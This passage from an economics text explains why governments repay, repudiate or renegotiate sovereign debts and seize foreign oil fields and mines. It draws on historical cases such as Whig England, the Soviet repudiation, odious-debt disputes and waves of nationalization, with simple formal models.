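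The growth of the debt is better evidence, since no Stuart king had borrowed anything like £17 million. But the later Stuarts had never tried to pay for a war as large as William's, so some of the growth came from his need for money rather than from greater trust.

### Which party had the majority

The political scientist David Stasavage raised a different objection, that a stronger Parliament could stop the king from defaulting but had little reason to do so. Most members of both houses after 1688 were landowners, who held little government debt and paid the land tax that serviced it.

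Suppose a default would cost member $i$ an amount $b_i$ on his own bonds and save him $t_i$ in taxes. If $x_i$ is anything else he would lose by supporting a default, he votes to pay when

$$b_i + x_i \ge t_i$$

Suppose a country of 100 households owes 100 and taxes everyone equally, so paying the debt costs each household 1. Twenty households own all the bonds, 5 each. If everyone votes and nothing else is at stake, the other 80 choose default. If only 30 households can vote, including the 20 bondholders, the country pays, even though parliament has the same powers in both cases.

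A landowner with no bonds has a $b_i$ of zero, so he votes to pay only if $x_i$ is at least 1. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, argues that the Whig party supplied this other reason to pay. Only 10% to 15% of members of the House of Commons came from the "monied interest", the London financiers who lent to the government. But Whig landowners wanted the financiers' support for religious toleration, a Protestant succession and war with France, and in return voted to service the debt. Party leaders in London could get a disloyal member dropped as a candidate, and more than 85% of members never crossed party lines in the votes for which records survive. Between 1708 and 1710, a Whig majority made up mostly of landowners raised the tax on land.

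The Tories, who opposed both the land tax and the growing debt, won a landslide in October 1710. Bank of England shares fell 20% between July, when a Tory ministry was taking office, and early November, and the government had to pay more for long-term loans. In 1711 it required holders of short-term navy debts to exchange them for shares in the new South Sea Company. Rates fell sharply once the Whigs controlled both houses again in 1715. Stasavage estimates that from 1690 to 1730 the government's borrowing rate was about two percentage points lower when the Whigs held both houses than when the Tories did.

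He had few loans to work with. Peace in 1713 explains part of the later fall, but the war can't explain the rise in 1710, because England had been fighting since 1702. The Tories also kept paying the long-term debt, so lenders may have feared them more than they needed to.

Robert Walpole, who led the Whig government from 1721, made the debt easier for landowners to accept by cutting the land tax, which lowered their $t_i$. He relied on customs and excise duties, which supplied 72% of tax revenue between 1714 and 1742, up from 33% and 43% in the two previous wars. Most of the people who paid these duties on everyday goods couldn't vote.

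### A French parliament would have defaulted

In 1576, Henry III of France called the Estates General, the national assembly, and asked for taxes to pay his bondholders. The assembly refused. Most of the bondholders lived in Paris, and deputies from the provinces saw no reason to send them money. They suggested that he withhold half the payments due on the bonds. Historians often blame France's poor credit on its kings' freedom from any parliament, but in this case the assembly was less willing to pay than the king.

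In 1715, with the Crown again close to bankruptcy, the duc de Saint-Simon urged the Regent to call the Estates General because he expected its members to choose default. He reasoned that the king's creditors, who were Parisian financiers and office-holders, would win few seats, that everyone else would prefer default to higher taxes, and that the Regent would escape the blame. The Regent eventually defaulted without calling the Estates General.

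France also had a national bank, which the Scottish financier John Law founded in 1716, but its creditors had no seat in any body that could protect it from the Regent. The bank printed far too many notes, and prices in Paris rose by 70% between August 1719 and September 1720, which wiped out much of the value of the state's debts. The Bank of England had similar formal privileges, but revoking them would have required a vote in Parliament, where the Bank usually had supporters.

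Saint-Simon's forecast is weak evidence on its own, because the assembly never met and it is hard to know what it would have done. The vote of 1576 is better evidence, since those deputies actually faced the choice.

### Cities run by their lenders

Europe's self-governing cities began to borrow long term in the thirteenth century, about 300 years before its large monarchies did. *What We Can Learn From the Early History of Sovereign Debt* (Stasavage 2015) compares 31 cities and states between 1250 and 1750 and finds that the city-states paid interest rates about two percentage points lower. Their revenues were no steadier than the monarchies', but their councils met often and controlled spending, and the merchants who bought the debt usually held most of the seats.

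Merchants sometimes lost their council majority after a revolt, so Stasavage could compare interest rates in the same city with and without a merchant majority. Rates were about 4.7 percentage points lower when merchants held more than half the seats, which implies roughly 2.7% instead of 7.4%. The councils kept their powers after these revolts and only the membership changed, so the powers alone can't have reassured lenders. The higher rates could instead reflect an economic crisis that both toppled the merchants and frightened lenders. Stasavage got nearly the same result after adjusting for city population, which would fall in a bad crisis, but this is a rough check on 73 observations, each covering half a century.

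The Dutch Republic copied the cities and was borrowing at about 3% by the early seventeenth century. Eighteen towns each sent a representative to the assembly of Holland, its richest province, while the nobility and the countryside shared one representative. Many of the men who approved the taxes had also bought the government's debt.

Other residents paid for this. City governments raised most of their revenue from taxes on goods and passed it to the merchants who had set the taxes. These taxes took a larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich one's. When a revolt brought Simone Boccanegra to power in Genoa in 1339, his government soon burned the list of the city's creditors. In Basel in 1402, a rebel leader proposed going from house to house to destroy the documents that entitled people to payment.

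Rule by creditors may also have slowed growth. Marginal Revolution's *European City-States and Economic Growth* (2012) summarizes a later paper in which Stasavage measured prosperity by population. City-states grew faster than other cities during their first 200 years of independence and more slowly after that, probably because ruling merchants kept out newcomers who would have competed with them. Stasavage told Novak and Slauter (2012), in *Small States, Big Credit?*, that such cities turned into "rentier-republics". He doesn't claim to know whether cheap credit left their people better or worse off overall. The credit paid for soldiers, and a weaver taxed to service the debt may still have preferred the tax to conquest.

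The same pattern appears in the nineteenth century, when other European countries followed Britain in making their ministers answerable to parliament. In data on 11 countries from 1789 to 1913, Stasavage finds that this reform lowered bond yields only where fewer than half of adult men could vote. His estimates imply that a country paying 6% would eventually pay a little over 5% after the reform, but about 7% if most men could vote.

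### Do democracies borrow more cheaply?

Modern democracies have the kind of rules North and Weingast admired, but they also give the vote to taxpayers who own no bonds. Kenneth Schultz and Weingast expected the rules to matter more than those taxpayers' votes. In *The Democratic Advantage* (2003), they argued that representative governments can borrow more, and at lower interest rates, and that this helped Britain outlast France and later the United States outlast the Soviet Union.

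Early studies of poorer countries found no such advantage. Sebastian Saiegh (2005) looked at 80 developing countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that democracies paid about the same interest as other governments and were more likely to reschedule their debts. Candace Archer, Glen Biglaiser and Karl DeRouen (2007) found that regime type made little difference to the bond ratings of 50 developing countries from 1987 to 2003, and that growth, inflation and past defaults mattered more.

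Emily Beaulieu, Gary Cox and Sebastian Saiegh pointed out in 2012 that such comparisons leave out governments that can't borrow at all. Suppose lenders turn away anyone they would have to charge more than 10%. Five democracies would pay 6%, 7%, 8%, 9% and 10%, so all can borrow, at an average of 8%. Five autocracies would pay 7%, 8%, 9%, 12% and 14%, so only the first three can borrow, also at an average of 8%. The two groups look equally safe even though the autocracies are riskier. The three researchers found that democracies had better access to credit, and that a democratic advantage appeared once they accounted for the excluded countries.

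This is a good reason to distrust the earlier results, but it doesn't show that voting itself reassures lenders, because democracies also tend to be richer and to have older courts and tax offices. Stasavage thinks researchers have had trouble finding a democratic advantage because democracy both limits what a government can do and changes who controls it. The limits help creditors, but the effect of the change in control depends on whether the new voters own bonds.

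### Governments that default to protect their supporters

A government can also default because the people who keep it in power would suffer more if it paid. *The Political Economy of Sovereign Default* (Hohmann 2012) models a government that needs the loyalty of only some of its people, and concludes that it is more likely to default if that group is small and drawn from a large population. Genoa was also ruled by a small group, but it paid its debt, which those rulers owned. A dictator's supporters are more likely to live on government salaries, contracts or subsidies, and every payment to bondholders leaves less money for them.

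Cameron Ballard-Rosa tested one version of this idea in *Hungry for Change* (2016). Autocrats often subsidize food in the cities, where a riot can bring down a government in days. If food prices rise or money runs short, an autocrat can cut the subsidy or stop paying foreign lenders, and he may choose to default because losing credit later seems better than risking a revolt now. In data on 43 countries, Ballard-Rosa found that autocracies were more likely to be in default if they were more urban and imported more of their food. In democracies, the effects were reversed.

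Zambia is one of his cases. In December 1986 President Kenneth Kaunda's government ended a subsidy on the better grade of maize meal, as its lenders wanted. Riots broke out in the mining towns, people died, and Kaunda restored the subsidy within days. The following May he broke with the IMF and limited debt payments to 10% of net export earnings. Copper prices had been low for years and Zambia might have defaulted anyway, but the riots help explain why it defaulted when it did.

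An elected government has city voters too, but it may also need the votes of farmers, who gain from high food prices. Elected governments that default also usually do badly at the next election.

### Lenders without a vote

A foreign bondholder can't vote in the borrowing country, so he depends on residents who hold the same bonds. In the country of 100 households, suppose foreigners buy half the debt. The 20 resident bondholders now hold 2.5 each and still pay only 1 in tax, so if they control parliament, it repays everyone, including the foreigners. Dutch investors who bought British debt in the eighteenth century benefited in this way because the Whigs wanted to be paid. If foreigners hold more than 80 of the 100 in debt, however, each resident bondholder holds less than the 1 he pays in tax and gains from default.

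If everyone can vote, foreigners can hold less of the debt. At least 51 households would then have to own more than 1 each, leaving less than 49 for foreigners. *Sovereign Debt Without Default Penalties* (2010) similarly argues that a state needs no outside penalty to make it repay if the median voter, whose vote decides a close election, would lose from default. On that view, a government that wants foreign loans should sell bonds widely at home.

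None of this helps foreigners who hold a separate bond, unless they can resell it to residents whom the government will pay. If the government defaults on that bond, the 20 resident bondholders lose nothing and their taxes fall.

Voters may reject a claim that only foreigners hold, as they did in Iceland. When the bank Landsbanki failed in October 2008, the government moved its domestic deposits to a new bank and left those of British and Dutch savers in the old one. Britain and the Netherlands compensated their savers and asked Iceland for nearly 4 billion euros. Icelanders rejected repayment terms in two referendums, by more than nine to one in 2010 and by about three to two in 2011. A European court ruled in 2013 that Iceland hadn't broken its obligations, and the money eventually came from the failed bank's assets.

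## Revolutionary governments and debts they did not incur

Revolutionaries who take power inherit the debts of the rulers they overthrew, who may have spent the money on fighting them. Like the Icelandic voters who refused to cover a private bank's promises, they are asked to pay for commitments they did not make. International lawyers normally hold that a debt binds the state, so a change of government doesn't cancel it.

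In the basic models of repayment, who borrowed the money doesn't matter. The money is gone by the time a payment falls due, and any government compares the payment with what it would lose by refusing. But a revolution can change what it would lose. Lenders may learn much less about a government from its refusal to pay the debts of a regime it fought than from a default on its own loans. New rulers who expect to do little business with foreigners also benefit less from preserving the old state's good reputation, and refusing to pay may be popular at home.

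### The Soviet repudiation

The Bolsheviks took power in Russia in November 1917. Three months later, the Central Executive Committee's *Decree on Annulment of State Loans* (1918) cancelled the loans of all earlier governments, including "all foreign loans without exception". But it let Russians of small means exchange up to 10,000 rubles of the old bonds for a new loan, protected savings bank deposits, and allowed co-operatives and town councils to claim compensation.

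According to figures published in *Pravda* that month, the state owed 60 billion rubles, about 16 billion of it abroad. Britain held 7.5 billion of the foreign debt, France 5.5 billion and Germany 1.25 billion. French savers held most of the foreign debt from before the First World War, while Britain had made most of the wartime loans. In *The Bolsheviks to Putin*, the historian Hassan Malik told The Business Standard that the repudiated debt was worth at least 500 billion dollars at 2020 prices.

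The Bolsheviks had a strong reason to refuse payment. A statement on an earlier draft of the decree, preserved in US State Department files, put the payments due to foreign capitalists at about a billion rubles a year.

Even so, investors did not treat the bonds as worthless. *Why Do Investors Still Hope?* (Oosterlinck, 2004) tracks the daily Paris price of a 5% Russian bond issued in 1906. It traded at 55% of its face value the day after news of the decree. Over 1918 and 1919 it averaged 56% and never fell below 45%.

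Holders of Russian bonds could hope for payment from several sources. Anti-Bolshevik armies were fighting a civil war, and their leader in Siberia, Admiral Kolchak, had promised to honour the debt. New countries such as Poland might take on a share of it. The French government might also compensate bondholders. It had helped sell the bonds to its citizens, 1.6 million of whom registered claims on Russia in 1919, and it had covered about half of what French investors lost on Mexican loans in the 1860s.

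Suppose investors saw a 50% chance that a new Russian government would resume payments, making the bond worth 85, and a 30% chance that France would give them 45, and expected nothing otherwise. The bond would then be worth 56. Economists call this a peso problem, in which a price looks wrong afterwards because investors allowed for an event that never happened.

The price movements fit this explanation. The bond rose 8.7% in one day in April 1918 on rumours of a counter-revolution, and reached 62.5% of face value in October 1919, when an anti-Bolshevik army was in the suburbs of Petrograd. *Hope Springs Eternal* (Oosterlinck and Landon-Lane, 2006) separates shocks to the whole French market from those specific to the repudiation, and links the repudiation shocks to the civil war, talks with the Soviets and hopes of a bailout. In some months, however, hardly anyone traded Russian bonds, so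 a large holder probably couldn't have sold at the quoted price.

### Genoa and the search for credit

The Soviets won the civil war but needed foreign loans to rebuild. In April 1922 they met their creditors at a conference in Genoa. According to the US Naval Institute's *Notes on International Affairs from April 5 to May 5*, the Allies offered to reduce Russia's war debt but insisted that it recognize foreign citizens' property rights and its debts to them, and they rejected Soviet claims for damage done by Allied intervention in the civil war.

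In *The Ambassador in Italy (Child) to the Secretary of State*, the American ambassador sent Washington a translation of the Soviet reply. The Soviet delegates argued that a revolution breaks with the past and needn't honour the obligations of the government it overthrew. They quoted revolutionary France's declaration of 1792 that "the sovereignty of peoples is not bound by the treaties of tyrants", and pointed out that France went on to pay only a third of its national debt. They also argued that refusing to pay the tsar's debts did not show how they would treat people who lent to them.

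The delegates still offered to take on the old governments' obligations, apart from the war debts, and to drop their own claims, if the Allies promised a fixed amount of credit. The Allies offered only to help their own citizens finance trade with Russia. Each side wanted a firm commitment from the other before making its own, and the talks failed.

Western bankers refused to lend until the Soviets agreed to pay the old debts. Carley and Debo (1997) found in *Always in Need of Credit* that the bankers kept up a tight embargo without any formal agreement. But manufacturers needed orders, and Soviet trade agencies played them off against one another. The Soviets paid in gold at first, then asked for short-term credit, and then for longer terms as sellers saw that they paid their bills. Most banks wouldn't handle Soviet promissory notes, which left the business to disreputable firms that charged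 very high rates.

In April 1926 Germany gave Soviet trade agencies a three-year credit of 300 million marks. The German government wanted business for its manufacturers and an ally against the post-war settlement, so it cared less about the old debts. International Viewpoint's *Reasserting debt repudiation ends with success*, an article by a campaigner for debt cancellation, lists later loans from the city of Vienna and from Norway.

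These loans were small compared with what the Soviets had saved by repudiating their debts. At the pre-war exchange rate, a billion rubles was worth more than 2 billion marks, so the German credit equalled less than two months of the payments the Bolsheviks had said they would otherwise owe. The repudiation still shut them out of long-term loans when they badly needed machinery. It is impossible to say how much of the embargo was punishment for default, because many of the same bankers and governments also feared communism.

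### Settlements after seventy years

Lenders eventually judged the Soviet Union by how it treated its own debts. By the mid-1980s few countries could borrow from Western banks on better terms than it could, although the tsarist bonds remained unpaid in Britain and France. The Soviet Union owed about $26 billion in Western currencies at the end of 1985.

The Soviet Union still had trouble selling bonds in London. It settled with Britain in July 1986, and the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that it was believed to want to issue bonds there because the price of its oil exports had fallen. Britain dropped a claim of £900 million and the Soviet Union dropped one of £2 billion, according to Papers Past's *1917 claims settled*. Each government kept the assets in its own territory and dealt with its own citizens' claims. Britain compensated its citizens with tsarist money frozen in British banks,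 so Moscow didn't have to provide new money.

France settled with Russia in two agreements, in November 1996 and May 1997. The French government told the Assemblée nationale that Russia paid 400 million dollars to end all claims between the two states from before 9 May 1945. In November 1996, Russia also sold its first international bond since the revolution. Some French bondholders still say that Russia owes them money, because the agreements ended the dispute between the governments but did not cancel private claims. The United States never settled for its bondholders, and an American fund has sued Russia for 225.8 billion dollars over tsarist bonds, according to bne IntelliNews's *Russia demands US fund withdraw $225.8bn Tsarist bond lawsuit*.

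### Odious debt

The Soviets claimed that a revolution could cancel any debt of the old regime. Alexander Sack, a Russian lawyer in exile, proposed a much narrower exception in 1927. He thought that debts should normally survive a change of government, but that a successor needn't pay a debt if three conditions held:

- The old government borrowed without the people's consent.
- The money did not benefit them.
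- The lenders knew both of these things when they made the loan.

Under this test, a successor government would have to repay a loan that a dictator spent on a useful road, a loan that an elected government stole, and a loan from a lender who acted in good faith but was deceived.

Governments had made similar arguments before Sack. In the 1860s Benito Juárez refused to recognize the debts of Maximilian, the emperor whom French troops had installed in Mexico. In the 1898 peace talks after the Spanish-American War, the United States argued that Cuba shouldn't inherit debts that Spain had imposed without Cubans' consent or benefit, and that the creditors had known the risk. *Odious Debt* (Kremer and Jayachandran 2002) notes that Spain never accepted this reasoning but took responsibility for the debt under the peace treaty. Spain had just lost the war, so the treaty is weak evidence of a legal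 rule.

The best-known ruling is in a 1923 arbitration between Britain and Costa Rica. Federico Tinoco had taken power in Costa Rica in a coup, and the Royal Bank of Canada lent his government money shortly before he left the country. The arbitrator, US Chief Justice William Howard Taft, held that Tinoco's lack of democratic support didn't matter. But he ruled that Costa Rica did not have to repay the loan, because the bank knew that Tinoco would use the money to support himself abroad. The case supports Sack's conditions about benefit and the lender's knowledge, but not the one about consent.

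Later tribunals have avoided the question. When Iran argued that a 1948 debt to the United States was odious, the tribunal handling claims between the two countries ruled in 1997 that Iran had to pay, but declined to take a position on the doctrine. A 1983 United Nations convention on what happens to debts when one state succeeds another doesn't mention the doctrine. Kremer and Jayachandran think lawyers have been reluctant to accept it because governments could use it to escape legitimate debts, and lenders might then stop lending.

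The conditions are also hard to apply. A government can borrow to build a hospital and use the tax money this frees up to fund its secret police. The investor who owns a bond today may have bought it long after the loan was made, without knowing what the original lender knew.

The law doesn't entirely favor creditors, though. An independent expert reporting to the United Nations in 2015 argued that the principle of keeping agreements has never created an absolute duty to repay sovereign debt. He thought governments had paid largely to protect their credit, so their payments don't prove that they felt legally bound.

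### Successors that paid or bargained

South Africa's first democratic government had about as good a moral case as any for refusing to repay the debt it inherited. The apartheid government had borrowed from foreign banks through the 1980s and spent heavily on the army and police. The Archbishop of Cape Town called for the debt to be written off as odious. But in September 1993, before the first free election, Nelson Mandela asked the world to resume normal economic relations with South Africa, and three days later the finance minister told investors in New York that the country would repay.

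Kremer and Jayachandran think South Africa's new leaders feared that refusing to repay would drive away foreign investment. This fits Cole and Kehoe's theory that investors judge a government by how it treats its lenders. Domestic finance also mattered, because South Africans held most of the government's debt, much of it through the public employees' pension fund. A refusal limited to the foreign loans would have spared them but saved the government much less.

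Nicaragua's Sandinistas made a similar choice after they overthrew Anastasio Somoza in 1979. Their leader, Daniel Ortega, told the United Nations that they would repudiate Somoza's debt. They changed their minds after their allies in Cuba warned that this would alienate Western capitalist countries.

Iraq got most of its debt cancelled without having to prove that it was odious. After the American-led invasion of 2003, some US officials suggested that Iraqis shouldn't have to pay for Saddam Hussein's weapons and palaces. Iraq owed about 39 billion dollars to the Paris Club, which agreed in November 2004 to cut the debt by 80% in stages, partly in return for Iraq following an IMF programme. Most private creditors later accepted similar terms.

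A legal fight could have taken years, since Iraq would have had to show how Saddam had used each loan. France and Russia, which were among the largest creditors, also had reason to resist a precedent that might cost them money elsewhere. But the United States pressed other governments to agree, and the UN Security Council had protected Iraq's oil revenue from creditors. Such help is unusual, and a successor government without it could expect less.

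Ecuador called some of its debts illegitimate to get a discount on them. President Rafael Correa appointed a commission to audit the country's debts, and in November 2008 it reported serious irregularities in how earlier governments had borrowed. Correa then stopped paying two bonds worth about 3.2 billion dollars, although the government could afford to pay. The bonds came from an exchange in 2000 under civilian rule, so they fitted Sack's test poorly.

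In 2009 Ecuador offered bondholders 35 cents on the dollar, and holders of about 91% of the bonds accepted. It paid about 1 billion dollars to retire 2.9 billion of debt. It kept paying a third bond, and it borrowed from China, partly against future oil sales. In June 2014 it returned to the bond market and sold 2 billion dollars of bonds at 7.95%, about five percentage points more than the US government paid. Even if the whole difference had been a penalty for the default, at about 106 million dollars a year it would have taken nearly 18 years to use up the 1.9 billion that Ecuador saved. Ecuador also went more than five years without selling a bond abroad, which may have cost it more than the higher interest.

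### Declaring a regime odious in advance

Kremer and Jayachandran proposed that an international body announce which governments are odious before anyone lends to them. Successor governments could then refuse to repay the loans without losing their credit, and banks would foresee this and not lend.

In their model, a successor repays an inherited debt only if the debt is no larger than the penalty for refusing:

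$$D \le P_r + P_s$$

Suppose a country that defaults would lose a reputation worth 7 billion dollars, and its creditors could seize property worth 3 billion. Banks will lend its dictator up to 10 billion, even if they know he will steal it, because the next government will repay them to avoid those losses.

A new government has to pay to protect its reputation if lenders and investors would take a refusal as a sign that it cheats, but it can refuse without losing future business if they would regard the refusal as reasonable. Either view can persist, but the more forgiving one is hard to reach without a public judgment, because each bank and investor would otherwise have to pay for its own investigation of the old regime. An announcement that everyone trusts could reduce $P_r$ to zero for a dictator's debts, and banks would then lend him only 3 billion.

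Lenders might ignore the announcement, so Kremer and Jayachandran suggest two ways to enforce it. Creditor countries could bar their courts from seizing property over odious debts, which would reduce $P_s$ to zero as well. Donors could also withhold aid from any government that repaid such debts. If the aid were worth more than the penalty for not repaying, the government would do better not to repay, whatever lenders thought.

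Kremer and Jayachandran compare this with a trade sanction, which a smuggler can profit by breaking. A bank that lends to a blacklisted dictator has to rely on his successor to repay, so even an unscrupulous bank has reason not to lend. Short loans that fall due while the dictator is in power are a loophole. They argue that he gains nothing from money he has to pay back himself, but a dictator facing an uprising may need cash this month far more than he will need it next year.

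Croatia shows how the proposal might have worked. In 1997 the IMF cut off aid to President Franjo Tudjman's government, partly because Western governments objected to the state of its democracy. Commercial banks lent it another 2 billion dollars before he died in December 1999. A public declaration in 1997 that his successors need not repay new loans might have stopped the banks from lending.

### Who would judge?

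A body that ruled on old loans would be tempted to cancel legitimate ones to help a poor country, or to uphold odious ones to help the banks. In the model, it rules honestly on a loan of size 1 only if

$$|\lambda_b - \lambda_p| \le \frac{1}{R}$$

Here $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_p$ are the weights it gives to the banks' welfare and the people's, relative to a weight of 1 on the truth, and $R$ is one plus the interest rate. At 5% interest, the right-hand side is about 0.95. A body that gave the people a weight of 1.5 and the banks 0.4 would therefore cancel a legitimate debt. Lenders who expected this would not lend to honest governments either.

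Kremer and Jayachandran would therefore let the body rule only on future loans. A dishonest ruling on a future loan couldn't help the banks, because competing banks expect to make no excess profit whether or not they lend. It would only hurt the country's people, by blocking a useful loan or by letting a ruler who would steal the money borrow in their name.

This doesn't remove favouritism towards particular governments. Kremer and Jayachandran doubt that any such body would blacklist China or Saudi Arabia, and they think the United States might want to blacklist Cuba whatever the facts. They would require a large majority of the judges to agree before a regime was declared odious. A regime with powerful friends could then go on borrowing as it does now, but a decent government's enemies would find it harder to cut off its credit. They also consider leaving the decision to the UN Security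 Council, but any of its five permanent members could veto a finding against an ally. A private organization could publish its own list, although competing lists would confuse lenders.

Most governments fall somewhere between a democracy and a looting dictatorship. Kremer and Jayachandran ask whether Mexico's debts from its decades of one-party rule, or American debts from before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, would count as odious. If a moderately corrupt government steals a tenth of a loan and builds a power station with the rest, its people may gain more than they have to repay, in which case a ban on lending would hurt them.

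Lenders might also avoid a borderline government before anyone had declared it odious. A bank's existing loans would remain valid after a declaration, but a government that could no longer borrow would have less reason to keep paying them. Kremer and Jayachandran would let it refinance old debts, which makes default less likely. But a bank considering a ten-year loan would still have to guess whether the judges will consider the government odious in year five, and would charge more interest to cover that risk.

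Exempting elected governments would protect many borderline borrowers and give a would-be dictator less reason to stage a coup. But it would also protect elected governments that steal. Kremer and Jayachandran note that rulers looted Nigeria and Pakistan during democratic periods, and under this exemption banks could have kept lending to those rulers.

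## When states seize foreign oil fields and mines

The Bolsheviks cancelled Russia's foreign debt and also took over foreigners' oil wells and factories. A seized well earns nothing unless somebody runs it, so before a government takes a mine or an oil field, it has to ask how well it could run it without the owner.

### The obsolescing bargain

A mining company is in a strong bargaining position before it digs. It has money and engineers that the government lacks, nobody knows how much ore is in the ground, and the company can still go to another country. So the government offers generous terms. Once the mine is working, the company can't take it away, and the government can demand more. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in 1971.

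Suppose a mine costs 1 billion dollars to build and then earns 300 million a year before tax. The company won't build it unless it expects to keep at least 150 million a year, so the government agrees to a 50% tax. Once the mine is built, the government could raise the tax to 90%. The company would still operate the mine for the remaining 30 million a year, because it would get nothing by leaving, but the government might never attract another mine.

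Vernon's argument was about mines and oil fields. Some researchers doubt that it applies to factories, since a manufacturer can keep offering new products and technology. In Mexico's car industry, local businesses came to depend on the foreign companies and lobbied for them.

### Starting small and paying the host later

A company that expects the government to turn on it can protect itself by investing gradually. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, worked out the best way to do this in a model where no court can enforce the contract. Each year the company decides how much to invest, and the host country then decides whether to keep the agreement or take the whole year's output. If it takes the output, the company never invests there again. The host keeps the agreement if

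$$t + \alpha V \ge y$$

Here $y$ is the year's output, $t$ is what the company pays the host that year, $V$ is the value to the host of everything it expects from next year onwards, and $\alpha$ is the factor by which it discounts next year.

The company wants to invest more, but that raises $y$ and makes seizure more tempting. Promising the host later payments deters seizure better than paying it more immediately, so the company pays nothing in the early years. As the promised payments come closer, the host has more to lose, and the company can safely invest more. Many countries similarly give new foreign investors a tax holiday, a period in which they owe little or no tax.

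In one of Thomas and Worrall's examples, good and bad years are equally likely. An investment of $I$ produces $4\sqrt{I}$ in a good year and nothing in a bad one, and the most efficient investment is 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, their formulas give the following path:

| Good years so far | Investment | Output if this year is good | Payment to the host if this year is good |
|---|---|---|---|
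| 0 | 0.29 | 2.17 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 2.65 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 3.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 3.95 | 0.68 |
| 4 or more | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.73 |

The company begins with less than a third of the efficient investment and pays the host nothing until the fourth good year. Over that time, the value of the host's future payments rises from about 2.0 to 3.6, and the value of the company's future profits falls from 7.4 to 6.4. The bargain shifts towards the host, as Vernon described, but here both sides planned the shift from the beginning. The company could invest the full amount in the first year if it also began paying the host then, but it earns more by starting slowly.

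Bulow and Rogoff's objection mostly doesn't apply here, because a state's savings can't replace a foreign company's technology and engineers. The company's threat to withdraw is weaker if the host state has learned to do the work itself.

Companies do hold investment back in practice. Imperial Oil cancelled a Canadian tar sands project in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme. When the company resumed the project, it planned to build in six stages, and an executive said this was to make sure the incentives were still there. Copper mines are harder to build in small stages, which is one reason mines are so exposed to seizure.

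### When an oil price rise makes seizure pay

Suppose a foreign company lifts 100 barrels of oil a year at a cost of 20 dollars each and pays half its profit in tax. A state firm would lift only 70 barrels, at a cost of 30 dollars each. Seizure would also cost the state 500 dollars a year in lost trade, lawsuits and other trouble. If the oil price is $p$, the state gains by seizing the field when

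$$70(p-30) - 500 > 50(p-20)$$

This is true once the price passes 80 dollars. At 60 dollars, the state collects 2,000 in tax and would make only 1,600 by itself. At 100 dollars, it collects 4,000 in tax and would make 4,400 by itself.

The seizure is still very wasteful. At 100 dollars, the state gains 400 and the company loses 4,000. The difference of 3,600 is lost because the state firm produces less oil at a higher cost, and because of the penalty. The state takes the field anyway because it bears none of the company's loss.

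The threshold depends on the state firm's skill. If the firm learned to produce 85 barrels at a cost of 25 dollars each, seizure would pay at any oil price above about 46 dollars. A foreign company that trains local engineers therefore makes itself easier to replace, but the government may refuse to let it operate unless it trains them.

With a profit tax of 70%, the state never gains by seizing the field. It collects 70 dollars for every dollar's rise in the price per barrel, as much as its own firm would earn, and it avoids the higher costs and the penalty that come with seizure. The company would prefer a 70% tax to losing the field, so it's not obvious why the state and the company don't agree on one.

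One obstacle is that the company must recover its drilling costs. Suppose it needs to keep 1,200 dollars a year to do so and expects an oil price of 50 dollars. It would keep 1,500 dollars under a 50% tax but only 900 under a 70% tax, so it would not drill at the higher rate. The two sides could instead agree on a tax of 50% on profit earned at prices up to 80 dollars and 70% on the extra profit earned when the price is higher. The state would then collect at least as much as it could make by seizing the field, whatever the oil price.

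A government cannot easily commit to such a tax. In an article for VoxEU, the economists Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin point out that the government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer, so it can raise the rate again after the company has drilled, or keep the higher rate when the price falls. Even Britain, which was not expected to seize the rigs by force, changed its basic North Sea tax several times and raised it from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982. A company that expects such changes will ask for better terms at the start, which makes a later government more likely to break the contract.

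### How often governments seize foreign firms

The political scientist Stephen Kobrin made the most widely used count of forced takeovers. According to the figures that Thomas and Worrall quote, 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976, through open seizure, forced sales, forced renegotiation or pressure outside the law. These firms made up about 4.4% of the book value of foreign-owned business in those countries. Another estimate is that governments took nearly 20% of foreign assets without compensation between 1956 and 1972, mostly in Cuba. Kobrin found that only a small minority of the countries seized foreign firms wholesale for ideological reasons.

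In *Sovereign Theft*, Tomz and Wright (2008) extended the record to 1929–2004. They used Michael Minor's list for 1980–1992 and Christopher Hajzler's for 1993–2004, and searched for earlier cases themselves. Seizures were most common in the 1970s, with smaller surges in the 1960s and the early 2000s. The count includes cases where the government paid compensation and covers only countries where Americans had invested.

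Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, found that governments were more likely to nationalize oil companies when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak. An earlier version of the study covered 73 nationalizations between 1960 and 2002, most of them in the 1970s. Nationalizations almost stopped when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s, and resumed in the 2000s when prices recovered. Even within a single country, seizures were more likely when leaders faced fewer constraints.

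One explanation is that a government deciding whether to seize an oil field weighs this year's revenue against the benefits of having an efficient producer later. A high price that may not last makes the immediate revenue more valuable relative to those benefits. The government is more likely to take the later benefits into account if a parliament or court can restrain the president.

Most of the evidence comes from the 1970s, however, when oil prices were not the only thing that changed. Mahdavi (2014) stresses that nationalization does a government less harm once others have done it, which could make seizures cluster even without a price rise. Tomz and Wright note that the wave began before commodity prices soared. The later revival supports the price explanation because it came after two decades with few seizures.

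### Why defaults and seizures come at different times

In the standard models, governments default mostly in bad times. Governments have two opposing motives for seizures, which Tomz and Wright call desperation and opportunism. Desperation is strongest in a slump, when the government badly needs money but there is little profit to take, while opportunism is strongest in a boom, when there is plenty to take but less need.

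Suppose a country's output is 100 in a boom and 50 in a slump, and foreigners receive 20% of it. If the country's benefit from consumption is the logarithm of consumption, as in the earlier examples, seizing the foreigners' share raises that benefit by 0.22 in either case. A government that worries about bad years more than the logarithm implies would gain more by seizing in the slump, and one that worries less would gain more in the boom.

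Defaults and seizures came in separate waves. Defaults peaked in the 1930s and 1980s, when developing countries were in severe trouble, and seizures peaked in the 1970s, when many of them were doing well. Tomz and Wright see this as evidence against the idea that one broken promise ruins a government's standing with every kind of investor. If it did, a government that had seized an oil field would have little reason to keep paying its bondholders, and defaults and seizures should coincide.

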